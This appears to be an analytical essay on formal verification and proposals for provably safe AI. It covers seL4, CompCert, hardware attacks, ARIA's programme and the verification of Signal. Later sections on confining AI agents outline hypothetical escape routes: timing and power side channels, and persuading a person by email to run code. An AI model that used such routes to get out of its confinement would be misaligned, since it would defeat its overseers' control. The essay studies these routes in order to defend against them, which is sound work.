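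Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the least from proofs, although they consider advanced AI extremely dangerous. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They argue that a proof about how an AI will behave in the real world may fail because people are wrong about how the world works, and they give Rowhammer as an example. They think that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle. They don't ask for one, since they accept that society should take justified risks. They argue for stopping development because they think developers know so little about the systems they are building that disaster is the expected result.

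Rowhammer shows that a proof can fail without warning, but proofs about physical systems can still be useful. Once engineers know about the effect, they can include it in the model and prove that a program avoids the dangerous access patterns. They can do this only for known effects, and a superintelligent adversary might discover a new one before they do.

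## How have formally verified systems held up in use and under attack?

Researchers have proved several substantial pieces of software correct since the 2000s, and other people have since used, tested and attacked them. The results are better evidence of a proof's value than arguments about what proofs could achieve.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine, so a mistake in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. Researchers in Sydney completed the first proof about it in 2009. Their report, *seL4* (2010), describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

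The researchers described the kernel at three levels of detail. At the top level, for example, the scheduler, which picks the next program to run, can choose any program that is ready. The middle level adds priorities and queues, and the C code adds the pointers and arrays that store the queues. The researchers proved in Isabelle that every step the C code can take matches a step that the levels above allow. The proof assumes nothing about the programs running on the kernel, so it covers malicious ones too. If its assumptions hold, no program can make the kernel crash, hang or write outside its arrays.

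*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that work on the proof also exposed 144 defects in the C code, after early use had revealed 16. Most were simple slips. For instance, the interrupt controller on ARM processors returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for 0. Many of the slips could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, because the 16 came from student projects and a port to another processor, not from a systematic search for bugs.

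Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took another 20.5, nine of which went into tools and libraries. The total cost was $362 per line of code. Klein and colleagues estimate that a second kernel of this kind would cost $127 per line, about twice as much as ordinary development. Both sides of that comparison are estimates, and the actual project took more than five times their estimate of the effort for ordinary development. The verified code is also somewhat slower, as its fast route for passing a message between programs takes 227 processor cycles, compared with 188 for the best unverified version.

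When developers change the kernel, they also have to repair every part of the proof that the change affects:

| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | One day's work | 2–3 days |
| A system call that combines existing ones | One day's work | Less than a week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' work | 1.5–2 person-years |
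| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Under 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The reply permissions were expensive because they broke properties that much of the existing proof relied on. The cost therefore depends on how closely a program's parts interact as well as on its length. At $362 per line, Linux's roughly 40 million lines would cost about $14.5 billion, and its many interacting parts could raise that figure. AI models that write proofs may reduce these costs considerably.

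### Conditions attached to the proof

In 2009 Klein and colleagues had to assume that the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the kernel's start-up code were all correct. They have since proved, for some processors, that the compiled program matches the C code, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. They have also proved integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission, and confidentiality, meaning that no program can read data without permission. They still assume that the assembly code, the start-up code, the management of the processor's caches and the hardware are correct.

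In a talk, NICTA (2013), the research centre behind seL4, listed further conditions for the confidentiality proof, including that devices send no interrupts and that direct memory access is off. Direct memory access lets a device such as a network card write to memory without going through the kernel, so a faulty or malicious card could overwrite anything. Many systems use it for speed, and the proof doesn't apply to them.

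The seL4 project says that some properties are available only for certain processors and configurations. In her talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that downloading seL4 does not necessarily give someone a verified kernel, and that "verified" does not mean free of bugs. Few developers of ordinary software list their assumptions this carefully, but a buyer who has only heard that the kernel is "proved" could easily overlook them.

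### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested the seL4 kernel against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Engineers installed seL4 and other carefully built software on an unmanned version of Boeing's Little Bird helicopter. They divided the existing software, much of which remained unverified, into compartments and relied on seL4 to keep these apart.

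DARPA then had a red team of professional hackers try to break the system. The team had six weeks and far more access than a real attacker could expect, including control of one of the less critical compartments. The hackers could not break out of that compartment or interfere with the flight controls.

This is strong evidence that the separation worked, because attackers who already control part of a machine can often take over the rest. We can't tell from the trial how much of the success came from the proofs and how much from the new division into compartments. The trial is also weak evidence about attackers who have years instead of weeks, or can tamper with the hardware.

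### A compiler under random tests

Researchers proved that programs compiled by CompCert, a C compiler, behave as their C source allows, given formal models of C and of the processor. The original proof covered neither the part of CompCert that reads the source text nor the assembler, a separate tool that turns CompCert's output into machine code.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers, including the far more widely used GCC and LLVM. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. Any difference meant that at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

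Testing found bugs in CompCert, but none in the stages that the proof covered, where every other compiler tested had some. Several were in the unproved part that reads the source code. Another arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted its 16-bit limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore sometimes produced instructions with numbers that were too large, though the assembler caught them. By early 2011, testing that used about six years of processor time had found no program that the latest version of CompCert compiled incorrectly.

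This test probably gives the clearest measure of how much a proof helps, because it ran the same kind of random program through every compiler. But the proof was not CompCert's only advantage, since CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer chances to introduce bugs.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that must stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a machine fails. Such systems are notoriously hard to get right, which makes them attractive candidates for formal proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading the code and testing it.

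"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three verified systems, some of which could crash a server or make it return wrong results. Eleven were in the shim, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None were in the proved protocols, which are usually the hardest part to get right.

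Suppose a proof assumes that each message arrives at most once. Real networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so the shim, the ordinary code between the proved program and the network, has to discard the copy. If it doesn't, a bank could pay the same cheque twice, even though the proved program handled each message correctly. A flaw in the shim can therefore undo the guarantee for the whole system, and developers may have given this small piece of code less attention than the part they were proving.

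### The Mars landing

NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021. Dickson claims that engineers verified its onboard software, referring to their use of a tool called PropCheck. But the article Dickson cites, Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars*, describes a narrower use of PropCheck, on the design of a chip in the navigation unit.

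The unit compared pictures of the ground with stored images and could direct the craft back on course if they didn't match. The chip timed the sensor data and processed the images. Its parts ran on several clocks, which is a common source of faults. If one part reads a signal just as another is changing it, the reading can settle on an unpredictable value. The engineers used a related tool to find where this could happen and added circuits to protect those points. They then used PropCheck to search for other design errors under every permitted input. Campbell works for Siemens, which sells these tools, and the article gives no figures for the errors they found.

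A proof about the chip could not show that the stored images matched the ground or that the engines would fire. To check the vision system as a whole, the engineers relied on tests that JPL's *Tricky Terrain Helping to Assure a Safe Rover Landing* (2021) calls rigorous. The landing succeeded, but one success cannot show how much the formal checks contributed.

Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for some 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave 80 per cent of it. The 20 per cent figure comes from *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* (Biswal and Annavarapu, 2021), which lists 35 failures and attributes six to software or programming, a category that includes wrong commands sent by people. Nine of the 35 are craft that never left their carrier or were lost with it. Without these, the software share rises to 23 per cent.

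Old missions also pull the figure down. Soviet probes account for 71 per cent of the losses, and many of them launched in the 1960s and 1970s, when spacecraft carried little software. Of the eight listed probes launched after 1990 that failed in their own right, four are in the software categories. Eight is a very small sample, and one of the four, Beagle 2, may be misclassified, because images from orbit later showed that it had landed without fully opening its solar panels. Even so, software probably accounts for a larger share of the risk today than Dickson suggests.

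A proof about the code would not have prevented all of these losses. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because a ground program produced thruster data in English units, while the trajectory software expected metric ones. Each program could have met its own specification. On Schiaparelli, a European lander, the trouble began with a gyroscope and then reached the software. Similarly, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993), a study of software errors in two earlier spacecraft, found that the safety-related errors mostly came from inadequate requirements, while the other errors more often came from the design. Dickson's conclusion therefore holds even if the 20 per cent is too low, because a proof about code removes only part of the software risk.

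### When the hardware breaks the assumptions

seL4's proof assumes that memory keeps whatever the processor last wrote to it. Rowhammer, the attack that flips bits in memory chips, makes this false. The kernel keeps page tables in memory, which record what each program may access. If a hostile program flipped the right bit in a page table, it could reach memory that the kernel had never granted it. The kernel's code would have followed its specification throughout.

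Speculative execution creates a different problem. To save time, a modern processor guesses what a program will do next and carries on before it knows whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces. In January 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that recover secrets from these traces.

Suppose a program has a list of 10 items and checks that each requested item exists. An attacker asks for item 5,000, a position in memory that holds a secret number, 7. The processor guesses that the check will pass, reads the 7, and uses it to fetch the seventh block of some other data. The check then fails and the processor discards the result, but the seventh block is still in its cache, a small, fast memory. The attacker measures how long each block takes to load. The seventh loads fastest, which reveals the secret.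 The program never returned the 7, so a proof about its outputs would still be valid.

The seL4 researchers had warned in 2010 that their model might be too coarse to capture leaks of this kind. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* now says that the hardware model omits some channels through which information can flow. The confidentiality theorem holds for the channels in the model, which do not include timing. Rowhammer is worse because it makes an assumption false, which can undermine even the properties the theorem covers.

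Developers have since added time protection to seL4, a set of mechanisms meant to stop programs from learning about each other through the timing of hardware events. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, explains that the proof of time protection must also show that the C code uses only memory addresses in the right partition. That work was still under way in November 2025, nearly eight years after Spectre became public, so attackers can have years to exploit a known effect before a proof covers it.

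### Where the flaws were

After a proof was complete, researchers found flaws only in unproved code, specifications, verification tools or hardware. A valid proof rules out flaws anywhere else, as long as the checker works. The cases also show how many bugs remained in those parts, from a handful in CompCert to 16 in the distributed systems.

An attacker who knows that a proof depends on its assumptions will target those assumptions, as the seL4 researchers pointed out in 2010. This also helps defenders, who can check a short list of assumptions instead of searching thousands of lines of code. But the list may be incomplete, since nobody building a kernel in 2009 would have thought to include Rowhammer.

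Recent accounts suggest that proof remains a specialised tool. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) analyses interviews with 29 practitioners. Twenty-two said that verification is most worthwhile for critical software, and ten raised its cost as a barrier. One called it "ridiculously expensive". More than half of the participants develop verification tools, so the wider industry is probably less enthusiastic. Some companies still find verification worth the expense. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) includes accounts from Amazon Web Services, which proves properties of its cloud infrastructure, and ASML, which generates control software for its chip-making machines from verified models.

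In *Escaping the Quicksand*, a draft of July 2026, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod count seL4 and CompCert among the field's successes but note that each success took a substantial group many years. They recommend writing precise specifications that a computer can also use to check test results, and attempting a proof only where more assurance is worth the effort. This would help with the weak point in the cases above, because testing real programs against a specification can reveal errors in it.

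### Systems with learned components

Most of the successes have come from systems designed to make proof easier. The seL4 team avoided several common features of C, switched off interrupts during most kernel operations and at first verified only a single-processor version. Attempts to verify less convenient software have gone worse. Klein and colleagues report that the Verisoft-XT project tried to verify Hyper-V, a Microsoft product that lets several operating systems share a machine, but gave up and demonstrated its techniques on a small, simplified substitute. In the 1970s, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, completed only a fifth of the proofs about its kernel's code in five person-years.

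A trained neural network is even harder to verify than Hyper-V, because nobody designed its internal steps and often nobody can specify its task. Eleven of the practitioners Brugger and colleagues interviewed said that verification needs well-defined requirements or is of limited use without them. Experience with kernels and compilers therefore gives little reason to expect a proof about a large network itself.

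This evidence is more relevant to confining an AI system. seL4's proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do, so it still applies if one of them is a neural network. In the helicopter, the red team's compartment could have contained a neural network that recognises objects in the camera's images. If the proof's assumptions held, that network could not have overwritten the autopilot's memory.

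But the autopilot may need the network's output. If the network estimates the helicopter's height as 50 metres when it is 5, the helicopter may crash even though every proof still holds. Engineers could put a small verified program between the network and the autopilot to compare the estimate with a second height sensor's reading and discard the estimate if the two differ too much. They would then have to decide how large a difference to allow and what the autopilot should do without the estimate. These decisions concern specifications and interfaces, where most of the flaws in verified distributed systems were found.

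A verified kernel used to confine an AI system also has to withstand attacks from that system. The human red team on HACMS had six weeks, while an AI system might look for a way out for as long as it runs and try timing channels that the confidentiality proof doesn't cover. Testing whether the kernel can hold such a system would require repeating the attack with a capable AI in the compartment, which is the kind of demonstration that advocates of provable safety want to build.

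## What would a demonstration have to show, and what has been built so far?

Goldhaber and Omohundro published *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, a list of fourteen projects, in August 2024. According to one entry, a demonstration should show that an adversary whose abilities the builders have listed "is not able to push a designed system into a specified unsafe state". For the water tank, the unsafe state would be any level above 95 litres. The adversary might be someone who can vary the inflow up to 5 litres per step but can't touch the sensor. The tank's proof shows that this adversary can't cause the unsafe state, but it doesn't cover someone who can jam the sensor.

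### The 2024 project list

| Group | No. | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and libraries | 1 | Better methods for writing specifications, with searchable databases of existing ones |
| | 2 | Translation between formal languages, so that a Dafny programmer can use Lean's theorems |
| | 3 | A library of statistical and machine-learning methods with provable bounds |
| | 4 | Formal specifications for every branch of engineering, based on physics |
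| | 5 | Formal models of security and cryptography |
| | 7 | A formal model of mechanical engineering |
| | 9 | A library of safety specifications that engineers can combine and reuse |
| | 10 | A development process based on a world model, a specification and a verifier |
| | 12 | Digital twins, which are simulations that mirror real systems |
| | 14 | Industry standards, and hardware that enforces treaties |
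| Physical devices | 8 | A mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick |
| | 11 | Tamper-evident sensors, secure memory and verifiable computing units |
| Complete small systems | 6 | Provable safety in one domain against a specified adversary |
| | 13 | Demo networks, such as a provably secure camera system or communication network |

Ten of the fourteen are tools, libraries or standards, because Goldhaber and Omohundro expected AI to improve quickly. They reasoned that a controller that takes a software team a year to build might soon take an AI an afternoon, so people should prepare for future AI tools instead of building much with current ones. They want the demo networks partly for political reasons. They expect the public to demand protection after a "warning shot", a disaster in which AI causes obvious harm, and governments could then adopt a design that already works.

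Hatfield-Dodds found most of the proposals too vague to have an opinion on. This is a fair criticism of the hardware project, which specifies components but no attack they should withstand.

### When survival counts as evidence

A result supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a company puts a "provably secure" computer in a shop window and nobody breaks into it for a year. If nobody tried, an insecure computer would have survived too, so the result is no evidence for the proof.

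A demonstration needs attackers who usually succeed against ordinary computers. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that proofs make a computer much safer and that they add nothing. If the proofs work, the computer has a 90 per cent chance of surviving an attack. If the attackers are weak and 80 per cent of ordinary computers survive too, seeing the computer survive should raise the observer's confidence in the proofs only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the attackers are good enough that only 10 per cent of ordinary computers survive, it should raise it to 90 per cent. The best way to measure the attackers' skill is to have them also attack an unverified version of the same system. The DARPA trial would have been more informative if the hackers had also attacked a helicopter whose software was divided into the same compartments but ran on an ordinary kernel.

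The attackers should be independent, because developers tend to test for the attacks they thought of while designing the system. The attackers also need the full design. If they spend most of their time working out what the system does, it may survive only because its design was secret, and it would lose that protection once the design leaked.

The builders have to publish their threat model before the attack begins, so that they can't rule a successful method out of bounds afterwards. For the same reason, they should state the property precisely, and it has to be one people care about. For example, a proof of Necula's memory policy that nobody could break would still not reassure anyone who needs a correct answer.

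A demonstration must also show that the system still does its job, because a computer that accepts no input is very hard to attack but useless. A fair test would measure speed, cost and false alarms as well as break-ins.

### A camera and a building

Goldhaber and Omohundro do not say what would make a camera "provably secure". One useful property is that nobody can pass off an altered picture as the camera's own. The camera could sign each picture with a secret key, and its builders could prove that the software signs only data from the image sensor. The threat model might allow an attacker to send the camera any message over the network but not to open its case. Hackers regularly break into ordinary network cameras, so it would be significant if independent experts had the full design and still failed to forge a signature.

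An attacker could, however, hold a high-quality screen in front of the lens and play an invented scene. The camera would then sign a picture of something that never happened. The theorem would still be true, but a court that relied on the picture would be wrong. The builders could honestly claim that the picture is what the sensor recorded, but they would have to explain to buyers that this doesn't prove the scene was real.

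The list also includes using digital twins to create provably secure buildings, with specifications that represent a wide range of human preferences. This would make a much worse demonstration. Residents want the doors to open in a fire and stay shut for a burglar, but a burglar can set off the fire alarm. Somebody would have to choose between these aims before anyone could prove the building secure. Publishing the plans of an occupied building would also help real burglars. Many buildings go for years without a serious break-in, so a year without one would provide little evidence about the proof.

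### What a small success would leave open

If the camera survived, that would show that engineers can prove a property of a complete device and that their assumptions can hold up against skilled people. It would be much weaker evidence that such assumptions would hold up against an AI with more skill and more time.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a proof's assumptions hold. Suppose each serious attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding a way round them. If twenty human teams each tried once, there would be a 98 per cent chance that they all failed. An AI that made a thousand independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts help only against assumptions, such as that nobody can extract the key, because the proof covers every attack within the model.

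A camera also avoids the hardest part of the problem, because its safety property is easy to write down. In the discussion of the list, a participant with a background in cryptography pointed out that proving a voting system correct is far less ambitious than preventing an AI from designing a biological weapon. He couldn't see how such a programme could be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the ambition is low only at this first stage. He argued that nobody could fully trust the social agreements he wants machines to enforce later without unbreakable hardware. His argument is a good reason to start with small systems, but it doesn't show that the later stages are possible.

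### How ARIA's plan changed

ARIA, the British funding agency, set out in 2024 to produce demonstrations on a much larger scale. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) names electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G networks as possible areas. ARIA hoped that success would create a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative safety guarantees is workable. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA would spend £59m and aimed to have a scalable proof of concept in one domain by the end of the programme.

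The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, using scientific world models and mathematical proofs. ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted to those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It divided the work into three technical areas, two of which it has since changed completely:

| Technical area | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
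|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding, now called Tooling | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates | Fully funded, with a wider scope that includes software and hardware verification |
| Machine learning | £18m for a non-profit organisation to develop the AI | ARIA cancelled it and moved the £18m to tooling |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy, clinical trials and telecommunications | ARIA dropped the second phase and offered £20m for cybersecurity instead |

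ARIA invited proposals for the machine-learning organisation in June 2025 and stopped the selection that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that they would more likely than not choose no team, because he expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. By then, his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

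ARIA changed the applications for a different reason. It had wanted to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. But according to its programme page, rapid progress refuted the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. In ARIA's revised thesis of May 2026, the new programme director, Nora Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient to attacks.

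This changes what the demonstrations can show. A gatekeeper that ran part of a power grid would have tested the main claim of the 2024 proposal, that a world model, a specification and a verifier can together make an AI's actions in the physical world safe. A verified firewall tests a different claim, that AI can produce proofs about important software quickly and cheaply. This claim is easier to establish, and the results on VeriContest already support it for short programs. If ARIA succeeds, Omohundro will have better evidence that AI can secure software, but that would not weaken Dickson's objections about the physical world.

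ARIA still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and may issue another call for applications in 2027. But the programme ends in December 2027, which leaves little time. Its earlier projects on physical systems will finish as planned. In one, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now building and testing AI tools with industrial partners. This is sensible preparation for a demonstration, because modelling a supply chain requires the knowledge of people who run one.

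Much of the remaining work is theory. ARIA lists 22 theoretical projects, of which seven had closed by August 2026. Together they are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a planned budget of £14.2m for the software infrastructure and the tools for using it. Such languages could be valuable to many later projects, but testers cannot attack them to find out whether they make a power grid safe.

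### Eight weeks to build, verify and attack

ARIA published its £20m cybersecurity call in May 2026. "Blue teams", typically of two to four people, build a piece of critical software and prove its main security properties, with AI doing much of the work. Each project receives roughly £2.5m to £3.5m. The teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, a separate "red team" attacks the result for one week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the cycle and choosing the next target.

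One of ARIA's example targets concerns WireGuard, software that creates encrypted connections between computers. Companies use it to link their devices into a private network, and a separate control program sets which devices may connect to which. The blue team would prove that only authorised devices can learn about or reach the others, even when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The attacker may tamper with the control program's messages, try to register a device without permission, or take over one legitimate device and try to reach others from it.

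The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the system that issues identities follows its rules. If an employee approves an attacker's laptop by mistake, the laptop becomes an authorised device and the theorem still holds. The claim is still useful because a device that has lost its permission should lose access everywhere, and the proof would cover every order in which such changes can happen.

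ARIA will judge each project on the importance of the target, the precision of the specification, the realism of the threat model, and how clearly the team explains what the proof leaves out. It will also consider how well the system withstands attack, how practical it is, whether AI made a real difference, and whether anybody is likely to adopt it. These criteria closely match the conditions for an informative demonstration. ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and bars any organisation from serving as both blue and red team. Teams keep ownership of the software, so outsiders can check the proofs but may not always be able to attack the product.

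ARIA's red team has only one week per cycle to attack, while the hackers who attacked the helicopter had six. ARIA also expected the team to handle three to five blue teams at once in that week. The red team can watch the blue teams throughout the build, which partly makes up for the short attack. But if a week-long attack has a 50% chance of finding an existing flaw, a flawed system has a 50% chance of passing one test. Its chance of passing seven, about as many as the schedule allows, is only 1 in 128. Since teams may choose a new target for every cycle, a system might be attacked only once, so it would be worth attacking the older ones again.

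ARIA also limits its claim to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist of sending data to a system. This excludes tricking employees, exploiting badly configured systems, corrupting the supply chain and using physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfect software would therefore leave 60 to 70 per cent of that cost, and probably more once attackers changed their methods. ARIA argues that defenders could then concentrate on the other kinds of attack.

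ARIA had planned for three to six blue teams, but its programme page now lists eight cybersecurity projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The first cycle was due to begin on 1 September 2026, so the first attacks should come in mid-October and the first review should end late that month. In September ARIA opened another call for blue teams, with quarterly reviews.

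### Sandboxes for AI agents

The project on containing AI agents comes closest to the original concern about advanced AI. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can run without access to the rest of the computer. Its builders could prove that a program inside can affect the outside only through permitted channels. A red team could then put a capable AI agent in the sandbox and give it a task that it can complete only by getting out. Running the same agent in a sandbox without such proofs would show whether they made a difference.

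Keeping the agent useful is harder. An agent that writes software needs to download libraries and send its work to somebody, and each permitted channel can also be used to cause harm. If the agent may send email, it can ask a person to run a program for it, and the sandbox would still have met its specification. Dougherty's plan is to allow only programs that come with a proof of safety, but this restricts the agent to tasks for which somebody can write a specification.

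ARIA's threat model also leaves out physical side channels, such as a computer's power use. Leaving them out may be reasonable when defending a server against distant hackers, but an AI runs on the hardware that confines it and can try to send signals by varying the load on the processor. A demonstration for advanced AI would have to cover such signals, at least by measuring how much information can leak per second.

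### Hardware that resists tampering

Goldhaber and Omohundro's hardware project aims to show that people can build components with mathematically provable security properties. ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to the design of the processor, because attackers can exploit any unproved layer. ARIA's list of possible applications includes proofs that a chip's circuit design matches its specification. But such a proof would not show that the chip resists physical tampering, such as drilling, and ARIA's claim about pure cyber doesn't cover physical access.

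A tamper-resistant chip would need its own threat model, listing the tools an attacker has and the time to use them. Suppose the chip must erase its secret keys before anybody can read them. Attackers could drill into it, freeze it, or cut its power at the wrong moment. Each attempt may destroy the chip, so the builders would have to supply many copies. If an attack works on one chip in ten, the chance that every copy survives is 59 per cent with five copies and about half a per cent with fifty.

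A demonstration should report how often the chip destroys its keys in ordinary use, as well as how often attackers obtain them. A chip that erases its keys whenever somebody drops it would be secure but useless in a phone, and in a data centre a false alarm could shut down a machine doing important work.

### Controllers for grids and robots

For physical systems, ARIA proposes using neural certificates. A certificate is a mathematical function whose existence implies that the system is safe or stable. It may be very hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which is positive away from the desired state and gets smaller at every step, so the system must keep moving towards that state.

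Suppose a neural network has to hold a power grid at 50 hertz, and *x* is the deviation from that frequency. In the engineers' model, the deviation would grow by 10 per cent each second without correction. The network adds a correction *u*, so the next deviation is 1.1*x* + *u*. A verifier shows that for every deviation up to 0.5 hertz, *u* has the opposite sign to *x* and is between 20 and 30 per cent of its size. The next deviation is therefore between 0.8*x* and 0.9*x*.

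The function *x*² is a suitable certificate because it falls to at most 0.81 times its previous value at every step. The deviation therefore never leaves the safe range, and a deviation of 0.5 hertz falls below 0.05 hertz within 22 seconds. The proof uses only bounds on the network's output, so it doesn't require an explanation of how the network works.

With a single quantity, the certificate is easy to guess. A real grid has thousands of interacting quantities, so ARIA would train a second neural network to represent the function and use a small trusted program to check that the function decreases. Nobody has to trust the training, because a bad certificate fails the check. But the check has to cover every state in the range, which becomes hard for the same reasons large networks are hard to verify.

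Such a controller is also hard to test fairly. No grid operator will let a red team try to black out a city. The attackers could use a simulator instead, but if it is based on the same model as the proof, it can't reveal what the model left out. For example, if both assume that deviations grow by 10 per cent per second, neither will show what happens when a power station fails and deviations grow by 40 per cent per second. The network's correction would then be too small, and the deviation would increase. Engineers would have to test the controller on a small, separate grid that can fail without serious harm.

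A robot arm would be a better subject. Its builders could add a backup controller that takes over from the neural network when necessary, and prove that the arm always stops before it reaches a person. Independent testers could push dummies into its path, put oil on its joints or cover its sensors, and count the collisions. They could repeat this thousands of times at little cost, and compare the results with those from the same arm without the verified backup. An arm that often stops unnecessarily would also avoid collisions, so they would have to measure how much work it gets done too.

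### A verified Signal

The best-known demonstration now under way is an attempt to formally verify Signal, an encrypted messaging app with more than 100 million users (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). In his November 2025 talk, Tegmark said that his group and the Beneficial AI Foundation were verifying the app, and that it "will be the first ever formally verified messaging app". In April 2026 the foundation, Signal and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced a public project called Signal Shot. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, describes it as a challenge to the community.

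The project has to prove statements about both Signal's protocol and the code that implements it. The protocol is the set of rules two phones follow to agree on secret keys and exchange messages. A proof about the protocol shows, for instance, that an eavesdropper who sees every message still cannot learn the keys. The code may still contain mistakes, so it needs separate proofs.

Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, gives an example from Signal's cryptography code. The code calculates with numbers far too large for a processor to handle at once, so it stores each in five parts. It regularly has to reduce a number modulo a prime *p*, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *p*. The programmers optimised this step for speed, and a reader can't easily see that it is correct.

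The trick is easier to follow with small numbers. If *p* is 97, which is 100 − 3, each hundred in a number can be replaced by 3 without changing the remainder on division by *p*. For example, 512 becomes 5 × 3 + 12 = 27, which is the remainder when 512 is divided by 97. Signal's prime is 2²⁵⁵ − 19, so the program replaces each 2²⁵⁵ by 19. The specification requires the result to have the right remainder and each of the five parts to stay within a certain size, so that later calculations don't overflow.

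People write these specifications, and AI agents can write the proofs, which Lean then checks. The foundation's software also displays gaps marked "sorry" and every unproved assumption. This is good practice because it lets anybody see what a claim of verification depends on.

In April 2026, the work was still at an early stage. The plan begins with separate proofs about the protocols and about individual functions. Later stages connect the two, then cover how the program manages conversations and how the protocols work together. In his presentation, Tegmark asked volunteers to help write the missing specifications and proofs. In June, Lean FRO (2026) still described Signal Shot as a "moonshot".

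Some parts of Signal already have proofs. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes work on a protocol that protects messages against future quantum computers and uses a formally verified program for one of its main cryptographic steps. Signal's engineers also maintain formal models of the protocol, which software checks automatically during development.

Signal is a good subject for a demonstration because millions of people care whether their messages are private, the app has to stay fast enough to use, and independent researchers already attack it. *Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) presents two practical attacks that break message integrity within Signal's advertised threat model. It traces them to poorly documented features that earlier formal analyses had missed.

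The attacks do not refute any of those analyses, but they show that Signal Shot's specification has to include the features relevant to such attacks. Thousands of correct proofs about arithmetic would not have prevented either attack if the specification had left those features out. The later stages, which connect the protocols and the code, are therefore likely to matter more than the number of functions proved. One fair test would be to give researchers the finished specification and see whether they can find another attack of this kind.

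Calling the result a "verified messaging app" would also overstate it, because the project covers only the protocol and its implementation in Rust. The app on a phone includes much more, such as the screen and the notifications, and malware that reads the screen can see a message however well the cryptography works. AI will have written many of the proofs, but a verified Signal would show only that AI can help make software secure, because nothing in it limits what an AI does.

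### Safety cases

Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 proposal because he considered it uncritical of formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He also wants strong assurance before anybody deploys an AI that could cause a catastrophe, but he would seek it by improving current techniques, combining experiments with proofs, and examining the whole system, including the people around it.

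Engineers have a name for an argument of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until somebody can support each with a proof, a test, a measurement or a record of past performance. For an AI agent in a sandbox, a simple version might look like this, with invented figures for the chance that each claim turns out false within a year:

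| Claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can use only the permitted channels | Machine-checked proof | 0.1% |
| The hardware behaves as the proof assumes | Tests for known attacks such as Rowhammer | 1% |
| Reviewers catch anything harmful in the agent's output | Trials with deliberately harmful output | 5% |
| Staff do not bypass the sandbox | Inspections and access records | 2% |

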